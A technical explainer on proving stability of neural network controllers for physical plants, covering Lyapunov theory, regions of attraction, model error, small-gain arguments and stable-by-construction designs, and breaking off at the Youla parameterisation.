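# Stability guarantees for neural network controllers: Lyapunov proofs, control engineering and assurance through development

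## What stability means and what a Lyapunov function proves

A neural network controller is a trained network that steers a physical system. Many times a second, it takes in the system's state, such as an aircraft's pitch angle and pitch rate, and computes a command for the actuators. Control engineers call both the physical system and its mathematical model the *plant*. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because the command changes the state, and the new state determines the next command.

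A control loop is meant to hold a system at an operating point, such as level flight or a power converter's rated voltage. Roughly, the loop is stable if the system returns to that point after a gust or a load change pushes it away. Training alone does not guarantee this. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error without a model of the plant. Engineers therefore have to prove stability separately, and the usual method comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. In 1892 he showed how to establish stability without solving the equations of motion, by finding one function of the state that keeps decreasing.

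### A loop small enough to work by hand

Most of the ideas fit in one dimension. Take the plant

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5,

where x is the deviation from the operating point, x⁺ is the deviation one time step later, and u is the command. With u = 0 the deviation grows by 20% per step, so the plant on its own runs away. The actuator is also weak: it can push by 0.5 at most. The controller is

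u = −clip(0.7x, −0.5, 0.5),

which pushes back in proportion to the deviation until it hits the actuator's limit.

This controller is already a neural network. A ReLU, the commonest building block of such networks, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them reproduce the controller exactly:

u = −[ReLU(0.7x + 0.5) − ReLU(0.7x − 0.5) − 0.5].

For small x, only the first ReLU is active and the bracket equals 0.7x. For large positive x, both are active and their slopes cancel, so the bracket equals 0.5. For large negative x, neither is active and the bracket equals −0.5.

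Putting the command into the plant gives the closed loop:

- for |x| ≤ 0.714 (which is 0.5/0.7), x⁺ = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step;
- beyond that, |x⁺| = 1.2|x| − 0.5, and x keeps its sign.

### Equilibria, kinds of stability and the region of attraction

An *equilibrium* is a state at which the loop stays if nothing disturbs it. The small loop has three equilibria, at 0 (the intended state) and at ±2.5. At 2.5 the plant would drift outwards by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 per step, but the actuator's full force is just enough to cancel the drift.

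Three properties of an equilibrium matter here, each stronger than the one before:

- It is *stable* if trajectories that start close enough stay as close as one likes. Formally, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a start within δ never gets further away than ε.
- It is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and trajectories that start near it also converge to it.
- It is *exponentially stable* if the distance after k steps is at most C·αᵏ times the starting distance, for some constant C and some α below 1. This adds a guaranteed speed.

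The second definition requires stability as well as convergence because, in some systems, every trajectory eventually converges but some that start arbitrarily close to the equilibrium first move far away from it. An aircraft that behaved this way would be unusable.

All three properties can be local, meaning that they may hold only for very small deviations. An engineer wants to know how large a deviation the loop can recover from. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. For the small loop, we can calculate it exactly. Let g = 2.5 − |x| be the gap between the state and the outer equilibrium. Wherever |x| exceeds 0.714, the next gap is 2.5 − (1.2|x| − 0.5) = 1.2g. A positive gap therefore widens by 20% per step until the state enters the inner zone, where it halves at each step. At |x| = 2.5 the gap stays zero. Beyond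 that, the excess over 2.5 grows by 20% per step and the state diverges. The region of attraction is therefore |x| < 2.5. No other controller could enlarge it, because beyond 2.5 even the full push of 0.5 cannot stop the state from growing.

### Lyapunov's theorem

That calculation followed every trajectory, which is infeasible for a real plant with a real network. Lyapunov's method checks single steps instead. The intuition comes from energy. A pendulum with friction keeps losing energy, so we know it must end up hanging still without computing its swings. Any scalar function V of the state can take the place of energy, even if it has no physical meaning, as long as it is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory.

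The theorem needs one more notion. A set is *forward invariant* if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on checking such conditions by computer, state the discrete-time version as follows. Let S be a forward invariant set around the equilibrium, placed at 0. Suppose V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x in S, and for some κ > 0

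V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for every x in S.

Then every trajectory that starts in S converges to the equilibrium.

The proof is short if V is continuous and S is closed and bounded. The inequality rearranges to V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). The trajectory never leaves S, so this holds at every step, and after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value, which goes to zero. For any small ball around the equilibrium, V has a positive minimum m on the part of S outside the ball. Once V drops below m, the state must be inside the ball, and it stays there because V cannot rise again. This is true for every such ball, so the state converges to the equilibrium. The same argument proves stability, because a trajectory that starts with V below m never leaves the ball.

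In continuous time the plant obeys a differential equation dx/dt = f(x), and the decrease condition becomes dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x), where ∇V is the vector of V's partial derivatives. V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt), so the conclusion is the same.

For the small loop, V = x² is a Lyapunov function on |x| ≤ 2. In the inner zone, each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. Further out, the fraction that remains is (1.2 − 0.5/|x|)², which grows with |x| and reaches 0.95² = 0.9025 at |x| = 2. Each step therefore leaves at most 0.9025 of V, so the theorem applies with κ = 0.0975, and the deviation shrinks by at least 5% per step.

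This guarantee is correct but rather pessimistic. It bounds the time for a trajectory starting at 2 to come within 0.01 of the target at 104 steps, when the actual trajectory needs 14. The set could also be larger. V = x² would still work on |x| ≤ 2.4, but it would decrease by less than 2% per step at the edge, and that decrease goes to zero as the edge approaches 2.5. A Lyapunov function gives a region inside the true region of attraction and a worst-case rate of convergence.

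### Why the region has to hold its trajectories

The theorem is false without the requirement that S be forward invariant. For example, let S be the box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, with x₁⁺ = 5x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0 inside it, and let V = x₁² + 100x₂². After one step V equals 25x₂², which is at most a quarter of its previous value, so the decrease condition holds at every point of the box. But the state (0, 1) moves to (5, 0), which is outside the box, where the condition has not been checked. V has fallen from 100 to 25, yet if the state doubles at each step outside the box, this trajectory goes to infinity.

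We can fix the claim by restricting it to a *sublevel set*, which contains all states where V is at or below a chosen value. Every state with V ≤ 1 has |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 0.1, so this set lies inside the box. A trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise.

Li and colleagues use a slightly less restrictive version in their 2026 tutorial. They let S be the part of a box where V < ρ, even if the boundary of the box cuts off the sublevel set, and add the condition that the next state must also lie in the box. From any x in S, the next state is then in the box and has V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so it is in S. In continuous time, the state can leave the box only by crossing its boundary, so they require that the velocity not point outwards wherever the sublevel set meets the boundary.

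Invariance is also why the condition has to hold at every point of S. The proof applies the inequality at each state the trajectory visits, and we don't know beforehand which states those will be, so a violation at even one state can invalidate the proof.

### The linear case

For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax, where A is a matrix, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1 (in continuous time, when every eigenvalue has a negative real part). Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one step of the loop stretches or shrinks the state along the corresponding eigenvector.

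A Lyapunov function comes with the same computation. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, gives the result in modern form: choose any positive definite matrix Q, and the equation

AᵀPA − P = −Q

has a positive definite solution P if and only if the loop is asymptotically stable. V(x) = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. The continuous-time counterpart, AᵀP + PA = −Q, is the *Lyapunov equation*, and Lyapunov proved it in his original monograph. It is a set of linear equations in the entries of P, and a computer solves it in an instant.

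The two-variable example shows why P is useful. As a linear system on the whole plane, x₁⁺ = 5x₂, x₂⁺ = 0 has both eigenvalues equal to zero and reaches the origin within two steps from anywhere. But its first step can make the state five times longer, so squared distance from the origin is not a Lyapunov function for it, while x₁² + 100x₂² is. In the inner zone of the small loop, A is 0.5, and with Q = 1 the equation becomes 0.25P − P = −1, so P = 4/3.

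### Why a trained network defeats hand analysis

One can always linearise by replacing the network with its slope at the equilibrium, then compute eigenvalues. This usually settles whether small deviations die out, but not how small they have to be. For example, the slope of the small loop at 0 is 0.5, but the limit of 2.5 on deviations can't be worked out from that slope.

A ReLU network connected to a linear plant forms a loop with one linear piece for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. The small loop has three pieces. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, though many of them never occur. Checking the pieces one at a time would not settle whether the loop is stable, even if there were time to check them all. In the outer pieces of the small loop the slope is 1.2, which on its own would mean instability, yet every state there with |x| < 2.5 moves inwards. Conversely,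 switching between pieces that are each stable can drive the state outwards. In *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, Löfberg (2026) makes the general point that, for loops of this kind, calculation region by region does not by itself settle what happens across the boundaries.

So the engineer has to look for a V that works across all the pieces at once. *Converse theorems* show that such a function exists if the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. José Luis Massera proved this for differential equations in 1949, and by the end of the 1950s, as Kellett recounts, he and others had settled most of the remaining cases. Results for discrete time followed later. Massera's construction adds up a suitable measure of distance over the whole future trajectory. For the small loop, starting from x in the inner zone, adding up the squares gives x² + x²/4 + x²/16 +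 … = (4/3)x², the same function that the Lyapunov equation gave. Each step removes the first term of the sum, so the function must fall.

Writing this function down requires knowing all the trajectories, which the method was meant to avoid computing. The theorem guarantees that a Lyapunov function exists but gives little help in finding one. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024), which describes training a transformer to guess such functions, notes that 130 years after Lyapunov's work, systematic derivations exist only in a few special cases.

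*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) shows that no complete recipe can exist. Global asymptotic stability, meaning stability plus convergence from every starting state, is *undecidable* for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, so no program can take the plant matrices and the network weights and always stop with the right yes or no. Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis had already proved undecidability for loops of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where sat clips each coordinate to lie between −1 and 1. Korda wrote each clip as two ReLUs, using the same identity as in the small loop, so a program that could decide ReLU loops would decide clipped ones as well. Restricting the question to the box where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 makes it no easier because, as Löfberg points out, every trajectory of the clipped system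 is inside that box after one step.

No algorithm can decide stability for all smooth systems either. In 1976 V. I. Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide stability for differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides. Korda (2026) proved in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that none can, and formalised the main theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. That result concerns plain stability, the property of staying near the equilibrium. In October 2026, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu) extended it to asymptotic stability, even for polynomials of degree three, provided there are enough state variables.

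These results are less worrying than they sound for someone certifying a particular controller. The hard instances are systems whose motion encodes the running of an arbitrary computer program, and engineers don't build autopilots that way. The results rule out a method that works in every case, but they still allow methods that often work.

Shevchenko and colleagues also report that every stable system in their class of equations has a Lyapunov function of a particular algebraic form, so a program that tries higher and higher degrees will eventually find it. If the system is unstable, the program runs for ever, and there is no formula for deciding in advance when to stop it. Practical verifiers, which check the decrease condition over a whole region, have the same limitation because they can run out of time before returning a proof or a counterexample.

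### What simulation can and cannot establish

The alternative is to simulate the loop from many starting states and check whether it returns to equilibrium. Engineers routinely do this, and it gives good evidence. Simulation can disprove stability with a single run that fails to return, but it can't prove stability however many runs succeed, because there are infinitely many starting states and the failures may lie between the ones tried.

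For example, four extra ReLU neurons can change the small loop's controller to u = −0.2 − 0.7(x − 1) between x = 0.999 and x = 1.001 and leave it unchanged elsewhere, apart from two very steep edges. Inside this window the loop follows x⁺ − 1 = 0.5(x − 1), so any state that enters converges to 1. Trajectories that start outside can also enter, such as those that start very near 1.25 and land near 1 one step later. In total, about 0.2% of the starting states with |x| ≤ 2 converge to 1. A test with 100 random starts misses all of them four times out of five.

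In one dimension, a fine grid would find the trap. A spacing of 0.001 requires 4,001 points across the interval, but about 4 × 10²¹ points with six state variables.

Random sampling also has a problem when the region of interest is a tiny part of the space. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart. The final region of attraction filled less than 1% of the training domain, so nearly all random draws would have landed outside it. They therefore chose training points in two batches, one from inside their current estimate of the region and one from outside it. After this first stage of training, almost all trajectories from the estimated region converged, but they still regarded the controller as uncertified because random samples typically do not show that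 a condition holds over a continuous domain. In a second stage, they searched for counterexamples.

Simulations are limited in time as well as coverage. If the small loop starts at 2.4999 in one run and 2.5001 in another, the states after 20 steps are about 2.496 and 2.504, and on a plot both seem to rest at 2.5. With more steps, the first will return to zero and the second will diverge.

The same problem takes more serious forms in flight control. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, studied an aerodynamically unstable aircraft whose elevator can move no faster than 10 degrees per second. They found a sustained oscillation that is called *hidden* because no starting state near an equilibrium leads to it. The natural test, a small push away from the operating point, therefore never reveals it. To find it,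 they began with a modified loop in which the oscillation was easy to predict, then changed that loop step by step into the real one, starting each simulation where the last had ended. They call simple computer modelling unreliable for such systems, and add that a run of finite length may not distinguish a lasting oscillation from one that is slowly dying out. The review *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models* (2015) quotes an earlier verdict on the crash of a YF-22 fighter in April 1992: "stability in simulations does not imply stability of the physical control system".

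A Lyapunov proof covers every starting state in the region, which simulation cannot do, but only for the model of the aircraft. If the real actuator is slower than the one in the equations, the proof does not show that the real aircraft is stable.

### Stability is not safety

Schoellig and colleagues distinguish stability from safety, and neither property implies the other. Stability concerns where trajectories end up. Safety, in control engineering, means that the state and the command stay within their limits at all times.

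Suppose x measures a rotor's speed relative to its set point, and the rotor resonates dangerously when x is between 1.0 and 1.1. Starting at 2, the small loop passes through 1.9, 1.78, 1.636, 1.463 and 1.256, then reaches 1.007, inside the dangerous range, before it converges. Suppose the only limit were |x| ≤ 3. A loop that stayed at 2.5 would stay within that limit but never return to its operating point.

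A state that is within a limit now may also exceed it later. At 2.6 the state is within the limit of 3, but the actuator is too weak to hold it there. Even at full force, the deviation rises to 2.62, then 2.644, and passes 3 at the ninth step. Safety therefore requires a forward invariant set that contains no forbidden state, and a Lyapunov proof sometimes supplies one. The set |x| ≤ 2 is invariant, so every trajectory that starts in it also stays within a limit of 2.2. This does not guarantee that trajectories avoid the resonance, which lies inside the set. For requirements of that kind, engineers use *barrier functions*, which are positive on the permitted states and cannot fall below zero along any trajectory.

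## Writing the stability requirement and modelling the plant

Before training or verifying a controller, engineers have to decide what they will prove about the loop and which equations will model the plant. A later proof cannot correct a mistake in either decision. The proof may be valid, but the property it establishes may be too weak to be useful, or may hold only for a model that differs from the real plant.

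### Choosing the claim

Asymptotic stability suits a loop in which nothing keeps disturbing the state once it reaches the operating point. In many loops, gusts, sensor offsets or a sticking valve keep pushing the state away, so it can only stay close to that point. The right claim for these loops is *practical stability*, meaning that trajectories converge to a small set around the equilibrium. The requirement has to give the size of that set.

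A network's limited slope can make asymptotic stability impossible. Sontag's 1999 survey *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example dx/dt = x + u³. The controller u = −∛(2x) turns this into dx/dt = −x, which is stable. A network of ReLU or tanh neurons can't reproduce that controller exactly, because the controller is infinitely steep at zero and the network's slope is limited. If |u| is at most 10|x|, for example, then |u³| is at most 1000|x|³. This is smaller than |x| when |x| is below about 0.032, so deviations that small grow. With u = −10x, the state settles near ±0.032 instead of zero, so the loop is only practically stable.

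If the disturbance is random, the stability claim may have to be probabilistic. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) considers noise that vanishes at the equilibrium. If V decreases on average everywhere in the set V < c except at the equilibrium, a trajectory from x₀ stays in the set and converges to the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. This bound is 90% for a trajectory that starts at V = 0.1c and close to zero for one that starts near the edge of the set. If the noise persists at the equilibrium, one can usually prove only that the mean squared deviation stays bounded.

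An aircraft following a climb profile has no fixed operating point. One can define x as the error from the desired trajectory and prove that x goes to zero, but each new trajectory may then need a new proof. *Contraction* avoids this. A closed loop is contracting in a region if any two of its trajectories there approach each other exponentially, meaning that after k steps their distance is at most C·αᵏ times the starting distance, with α below 1. If the loop can follow the desired trajectory, all its other trajectories in the region converge to it.

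Contraction is a stronger requirement than convergence to a point. In the small loop, the states 1 and 2 move to 0.7 and 1.9, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 1.2 even though both return to zero. The loop contracts in ordinary distance only in its inner zone. Contraction theory also allows a *metric*, a measure of distance whose scale varies from place to place. Finding a suitable metric is much like searching for V. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes training a network to be the metric and reports the first formally verified metric for a pendulum with a neural controller.

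The claim must also state the region where it holds. A global claim can suit a plant that is stable on its own, but it is false for an unstable linear plant with a limited actuator. Claims for neural controllers usually cover a bounded region, partly because most verifiers need one to search.

Proofs are simplest when the controller can measure the full state, but an encoder on a pendulum, for instance, measures the angle and not the speed. The controller then has to estimate the speed or store recent measurements. The estimate or stored measurements become part of the closed loop's state, so V must decrease for the plant and this memory together, and the region must also limit the initial estimation error.

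Finally, a digital controller measures the state, computes a command and holds it until the next sample. A discrete-time proof matches this but covers only the sampling instants, while a continuous-time proof covers every instant but assumes that the controller reacts immediately. Sontag's definition of stabilisation connects the two by requiring that, for any starting region and any small target set, a fast enough sampling rate brings the state into the target. The definition does not give this rate, and sampling too slowly can make a loop unstable. For example, if the small loop's controller updated its command only at every fourth step, a small deviation x would become 0.5x, −0.1x, −0.82x and then −1.684x before the next update.

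### A requirement for the small loop

Suppose the small plant is a chemical reactor that should stay at 150 °C. The reaction speeds up as it warms, so the temperature runs away without control. Let one unit of x be 10 °C. A usable requirement could read:

- **Operating point:** 150 °C, with the coolant valve at its normal setting (x = 0, u = 0).
- **Region:** every starting temperature from 130 to 170 °C (|x| ≤ 2).
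- **Actuator limit:** the coolant can shift the temperature by at most 5 °C per step in either direction (|u| ≤ 0.5).
- **Sampling:** the controller reads the temperature every 10 seconds and holds its command in between.
- **Disturbance:** outside influences add at most 0.5 °C per step.
- **Undisturbed behaviour:** the deviation shrinks by at least 5% per step.
- **Disturbed behaviour:** the temperature stays between 130 and 170 °C and settles within 1.5 °C of 150 °C.

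A fuller version would add margins for gain and delay. Numbers like these let engineers trace each line to a test later and find gaps in the requirement. For example, the plant's operators might need the reactor to be within 0.1 °C of its set point in three minutes. From 170 °C, the undisturbed loop gets there in 14 steps, or 140 seconds, but the 5% decay rate only guarantees that it will get there within 104 steps, which take more than 17 minutes, so the operators would need a separate proof of settling time.

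### What the actuator allows

The small plant's limit of 2.5 applies to every controller, however it was trained, so none can bring the reactor back from 175 °C. The limit equals u_max/(a − 1), where a is the growth factor and u_max is the actuator limit. More training would not help the reactor recover from 190 °C, where x = 4. That would take a larger valve, so that the coolant could shift the temperature by more than 8 °C per step.

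A *control-Lyapunov function* extends this reasoning to plants that are too complicated for such a calculation. It is a function V, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, such that at every other state *some* available command makes V fall. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, which applies to one particular controller, it shows what is possible with the plant before anyone has chosen a controller. For the small plant and V = x², a command lowers V at a positive x if it lies between −2.2x and −0.2x. The actuator can only supply commands from −0.5 to 0.5, so the two ranges overlap only when 0.2x < 0.5, which again gives a limit of x = 2.5. *Unifying Controller Design for Stabilizing Nonlinear Systems with Norm-Bounded Control Inputs* (2024) uses the same idea in higher dimensions, where the set of commands that lower V must overlap the set within the actuator's limit.

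In 1983 Zvi Artstein proved that this kind of function is as good as a controller. His theorem concerns continuous-time plants in which the command enters linearly, dx/dt = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, possibly with several commands. Such a plant has a differentiable control-Lyapunov function if and only if some feedback controller stabilises it from every starting state, where the controller's slope must be locally bounded everywhere except perhaps at the equilibrium. One direction follows from the converse theorems: given a stabilising controller, they supply a V. Artstein's proof of the other direction did not construct the controller, but Sontag found an explicit formula in 1989. Let a be the rate at which V changes with no command, and b the change in that rate per unit of command. Then take

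u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, or u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting this gives dV/dt = a + bu = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative. Where b = 0, the command has no effect on V, but the definition of V ensures that a is negative there. For dx/dt = x + u and V = x²/2, the formula gives u = −(1 + √2)x.

At x = 2 that controller outputs a command of −4.8, which the actuator may not be able to deliver. *From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024) mentions a bounded version of the formula, which works if commands from the bounded set can make V fall.

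Some plants have no continuous stabilising controller, even with unlimited actuators. Sontag's example is a shopping cart that has to stop at a given position and orientation. Roger Brockett proved that a continuous controller can do this only if states and commands near the target can produce small velocities in every direction. Because its wheels don't slip, a cart close to its target orientation cannot move straight sideways. An ordinary network computes its command as a continuous function of the current state, so training cannot make it asymptotically stabilise the cart at the target. Engineers can add a switching rule, let the command depend on time as well as state, or change the claim, for example to following a path.

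### Where the model comes from

Engineers traditionally derive the model of the plant from physics. They write down the balance of forces, heat or current and measure the constants. The form of the equations is usually trustworthy, but the constants are uncertain and the equations omit effects such as friction or flexing.

*System identification* fits the constants to recorded data, typically by least squares. Records of normal operation often don't vary enough to determine the constants. Near its operating point, the small loop always has u = −0.7x and x⁺ = 0.5x. The plant x⁺ = 1.3x + 1.143u also fits those records perfectly, but its recoverable region ends at about 1.9, short of the required 2. Telling the plants apart requires adding test commands that the controller would not have issued.

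A neural network can learn the plant's dynamics when engineers don't know the form of the equations, but its error between data points is hard to bound. One way is to use limits on how fast the network's output and the true dynamics can change with the state. The error at a new state is then at most the error at the nearest sample, plus the distance to that sample times the sum of the two maximum slopes. Engineers can compute a bound on the network's slope from its weights, but they have to assume one for the real plant.

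*Direct* design finds a controller from recorded data without first modelling the plant. It rests mainly on a result by Jan Willems and colleagues: for a controllable linear plant, one sufficiently varied recording is enough to generate every other possible trajectory. Suppose two measurements of the small plant start from x = 1. With u = 0 the next state is 1.2, and with u = −0.5 it is 0.7. Weighting the measurements by −0.4 and 1.4 keeps the state at 1 and gives a command of −0.7 and a next state of −0.48 + 0.98 = 0.5. This is the closed loop's response with a gain of 0.7, found without working out any coefficient of the plant. Schoellig and colleagues describe the general method, which searches for a set of weights that gives both a stabilising gain and a quadratic Lyapunov function. In its basic form, it requires a linear plant, noise-free measurements of the state, and records in which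 states and commands vary independently. Extensions handle bounded noise and some nonlinear plants.

### A levitated ball and 50 samples

Data-based design methods still assume a great deal. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (August 2026), Hu, Liu and Wang first identify a model, then train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function on it together. They assume that engineers know every kind of term that can occur in the plant's equations and lack only the coefficients. Including extra terms does no harm, but omitting one that occurs in the plant invalidates the model. They also assume that both the state and its rate of change can be measured.

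Hu and colleagues' example with actuator limits is an iron ball hanging below an electromagnet. The state consists of the coil's magnetic flux, the air gap and the ball's momentum. The controller should hold the gap at 7 mm, starting from up to 1.5 mm away, and can change the coil voltage by at most 2 volts from its equilibrium value. A tanh function at the network's output enforces this voltage limit, so the limit needs no separate proof. They simulated 50 noise-free samples, with states and commands drawn at random from the permitted ranges. They supplied only the six terms in the simulated equations, so the data determined the coefficients exactly. On a real rig, nobody could set the ball to 50 arbitrary combinations of flux, gap and momentum, and sensors would add noise.

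They then ran dReal, a solver that proves inequalities over whole boxes of states. With each variable scaled to between −1 and 1, dReal certified that V is positive and decreasing everywhere in the cube except in a ball of radius 0.04 around the equilibrium. Inside the ball they linearised the loop and bounded the linearisation error, which gave convergence from anywhere within a radius of 0.0617. But the error bound uses the largest curvature found at densely sampled points, so this step is not a strict proof. The guarantee also doesn't cover the whole cube, only starting states in a sublevel set of V that fits inside it.

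Hu and colleagues do account for noise in one version of their method, which requires V to fall for every plant consistent with the data. They demonstrate this version only on a pendulum, with errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate of change. Their bound on the total error grows with the number of samples, so extra data make the proof harder. Hu and colleagues could still certify stability with 1,000 samples.

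### When the model is wrong

Suppose the reactor's true growth factor is 1.3, not the model's 1.2. Near the operating point the difference is easy to miss, because each step leaves 60% of the deviation instead of 50%. At 170 °C, with the coolant at its limit, x goes from 2 to 1.3 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.1, then to 2.23, and the reactor runs away. The boundary of the region of attraction has shrunk from 2.5 to 0.5/0.3 = 1.667, so a certificate for |x| ≤ 2 is still correct for the model but false for the reactor.

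The remedy is to include the possible error in the decrease condition. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, write the true dynamics as the model f plus an unknown error d, whose size at state x is at most ε(x). The error does most damage when it points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so

dV/dt ≤ ∇V(x)·f(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖ε(x).

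If the right-hand side is negative, V falls for every plant within the error bound.

Close to the equilibrium this usually fails. For a typical V, the decrease due to the model shrinks with the square of the distance from the equilibrium, while the error term shrinks only in proportion to the distance if ε stays above zero. Wei and colleagues therefore require the decrease only outside a small ball and prove practical stability, meaning that the state ends up in a sublevel set that contains the ball and can be somewhat larger. Asymptotic stability remains possible if the error vanishes at the equilibrium and grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. For the error to vanish there, the model's equilibrium must coincide exactly with the plant's.

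In the small loop, an error of up to δ in the growth factor adds at most δ|x| to the next deviation. At |x| = 2 the next deviation is then at most 1.9 + 2δ, which is below 2 if δ is below 0.05. The certificate for |x| ≤ 2 therefore holds for any growth factor below 1.25, so identification needs to show that the factor is below 1.25. That would be hard to show with experiments close to the operating point, because at a deviation of 1 °C the difference between 1.2 and 1.25 changes the next reading by only 0.05 °C. At a deviation of 20 °C it changes the reading by 1 °C, but few operators would let engineers experiment there.

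Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the error bound. A deterministic bound needs a hard assumption, such as a maximum size for every measurement error or a maximum slope for the unknown dynamics. A probabilistic bound needs assumptions about how the noise is distributed and what kind of function describes the dynamics. A Gaussian process, for example, predicts a value with an uncertainty band around it. Schoellig and colleagues fitted one to measurements of a hilly road with a stretch of data missing. With well-chosen settings, the band widened over the gap, but with badly chosen ones, the predictions there were wrong and the band was too narrow.

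A probabilistic bound must also hold at all states in the region at once, because the proof uses all of them. Even then, 95% confidence in the model does not mean that 95% of runs will converge. Su and colleagues' probability concerns noise that differs on every run, but a plant outside the error bound stays outside it, so its loop may fail from the same starting states every time.

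## Designing controllers that are stable by construction

Most training algorithms adjust a network's weights to reduce a loss, and the weights can make the control loop unstable during training or when it ends. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a controller structure that keeps the loop stable for any setting of the weights. One stability proof then covers every controller that training could produce, whatever the loss or training algorithm.

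A controller with a single weight is easy to make stable by construction. The command u = −kx turns the small plant into x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x, which is stable before saturation whenever k is between 0.2 and 2.2. If k = 1.2 + tanh(θ), k stays in that range whatever value training gives θ. Several constructions do the same for controllers with thousands of weights. Each fixes part of the controller in advance and requires some knowledge of the plant.

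### A working controller plus a bounded correction

The simplest construction adds a network's output to the command of a classical controller that already stabilises the plant. The loop performs reasonably from the start, and operators can switch the network off. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, used this construction to keep a loop stable while the network was learning. Kretchmar calculated how far the weights could move without invalidating the stability proof, let the network learn within that region, and repeated the calculation when the weights left it.

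A size limit built into the network makes the repeated calculation unnecessary. In the small loop, let the command be u = −0.7x + e(x), where the learned correction satisfies |e(x)| ≤ L|x|. Before saturation,

|x⁺| = |0.5x + e(x)| ≤ (0.5 + L)|x|,

so any L below 0.5 suffices, whatever the shape of e. With L = 0.4 the deviation shrinks by at least 10% per step. The command stays within the actuator's limit as long as |x| ≤ 0.5/(0.7 + L), which for L = 0.4 is about 0.45, or 4.5 °C in the reactor. A proof for the required 20 °C has to take the clipping into account.

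One way to enforce the limit is to bound the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A ReLU never stretches distances, so the constant is at most the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Dividing each matrix by its norm whenever the norm exceeds 1 gives a network N with a constant of at most 1. The correction e(x) = 0.4(N(x) − N(0)) then satisfies the limit for all weights, and subtracting N(0) keeps the equilibrium at zero.

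The general result behind this calculation is the *small-gain theorem*, which Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, stated for nonlinear systems. The gain γ of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size, where the size ‖·‖ of a signal is the square root of its squared values added up over time. Connect two systems with finite gains γ₁ and γ₂ in a loop. If

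γ₁γ₂ < 1,

then external signals of finite size produce only signals of finite size inside the loop. The proof takes two lines in LTH's *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, from the engineering faculty at Lund University. Let r₁ and r₂ be the external signals and e₁ the input to the first system. Going once round the loop gives ‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖r₁‖ + γ₂(‖r₂‖ + γ₁‖e₁‖), and collecting the e₁ terms gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖r₁‖ + γ₂‖r₂‖)/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

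In the small loop, one system is x⁺ = 0.5x + e. Its gain is 2, because a constant e of 1 pushes x towards 2. The other is the correction, which has gain L, so the condition 2L < 1 again gives L < 0.5. The engineer needs to know only the plant's gain under its base controller, not its full equations.

The theorem is conservative because it doesn't account for the correction's sign. A linear correction e = sx leaves the small loop stable for any s between −1.5 and 0.5, but the theorem guarantees stability only between −0.5 and 0.5. It doesn't cover s = −0.5, which would bring the state to zero in one step. LTH gives a continuous-time loop that is stable for every feedback gain K ≥ 0, but the theorem proves stability only for K below ½. The small loop's limit of 0.5 can't be relaxed if we know only the correction's gain, since e = 0.5x has a gain of exactly 0.5 and keeps the state where it is.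 *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a refined version of the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for robust stability in broad classes of systems.

A better base controller allows a larger L. With −1.2x in place of −0.7x, the bound becomes |x⁺| ≤ L|x|, so any L below 1 is enough for stability.

### The Youla parameterisation

In the 1970s Dante Youla and colleagues found a way to describe all the linear controllers that stabilise a given linear plant. Given one stabilising controller, every other consists of that controller plus a freely chosen stable system, Q. The controller contains a model that predicts each measurement, and Q takes the prediction error as its input.

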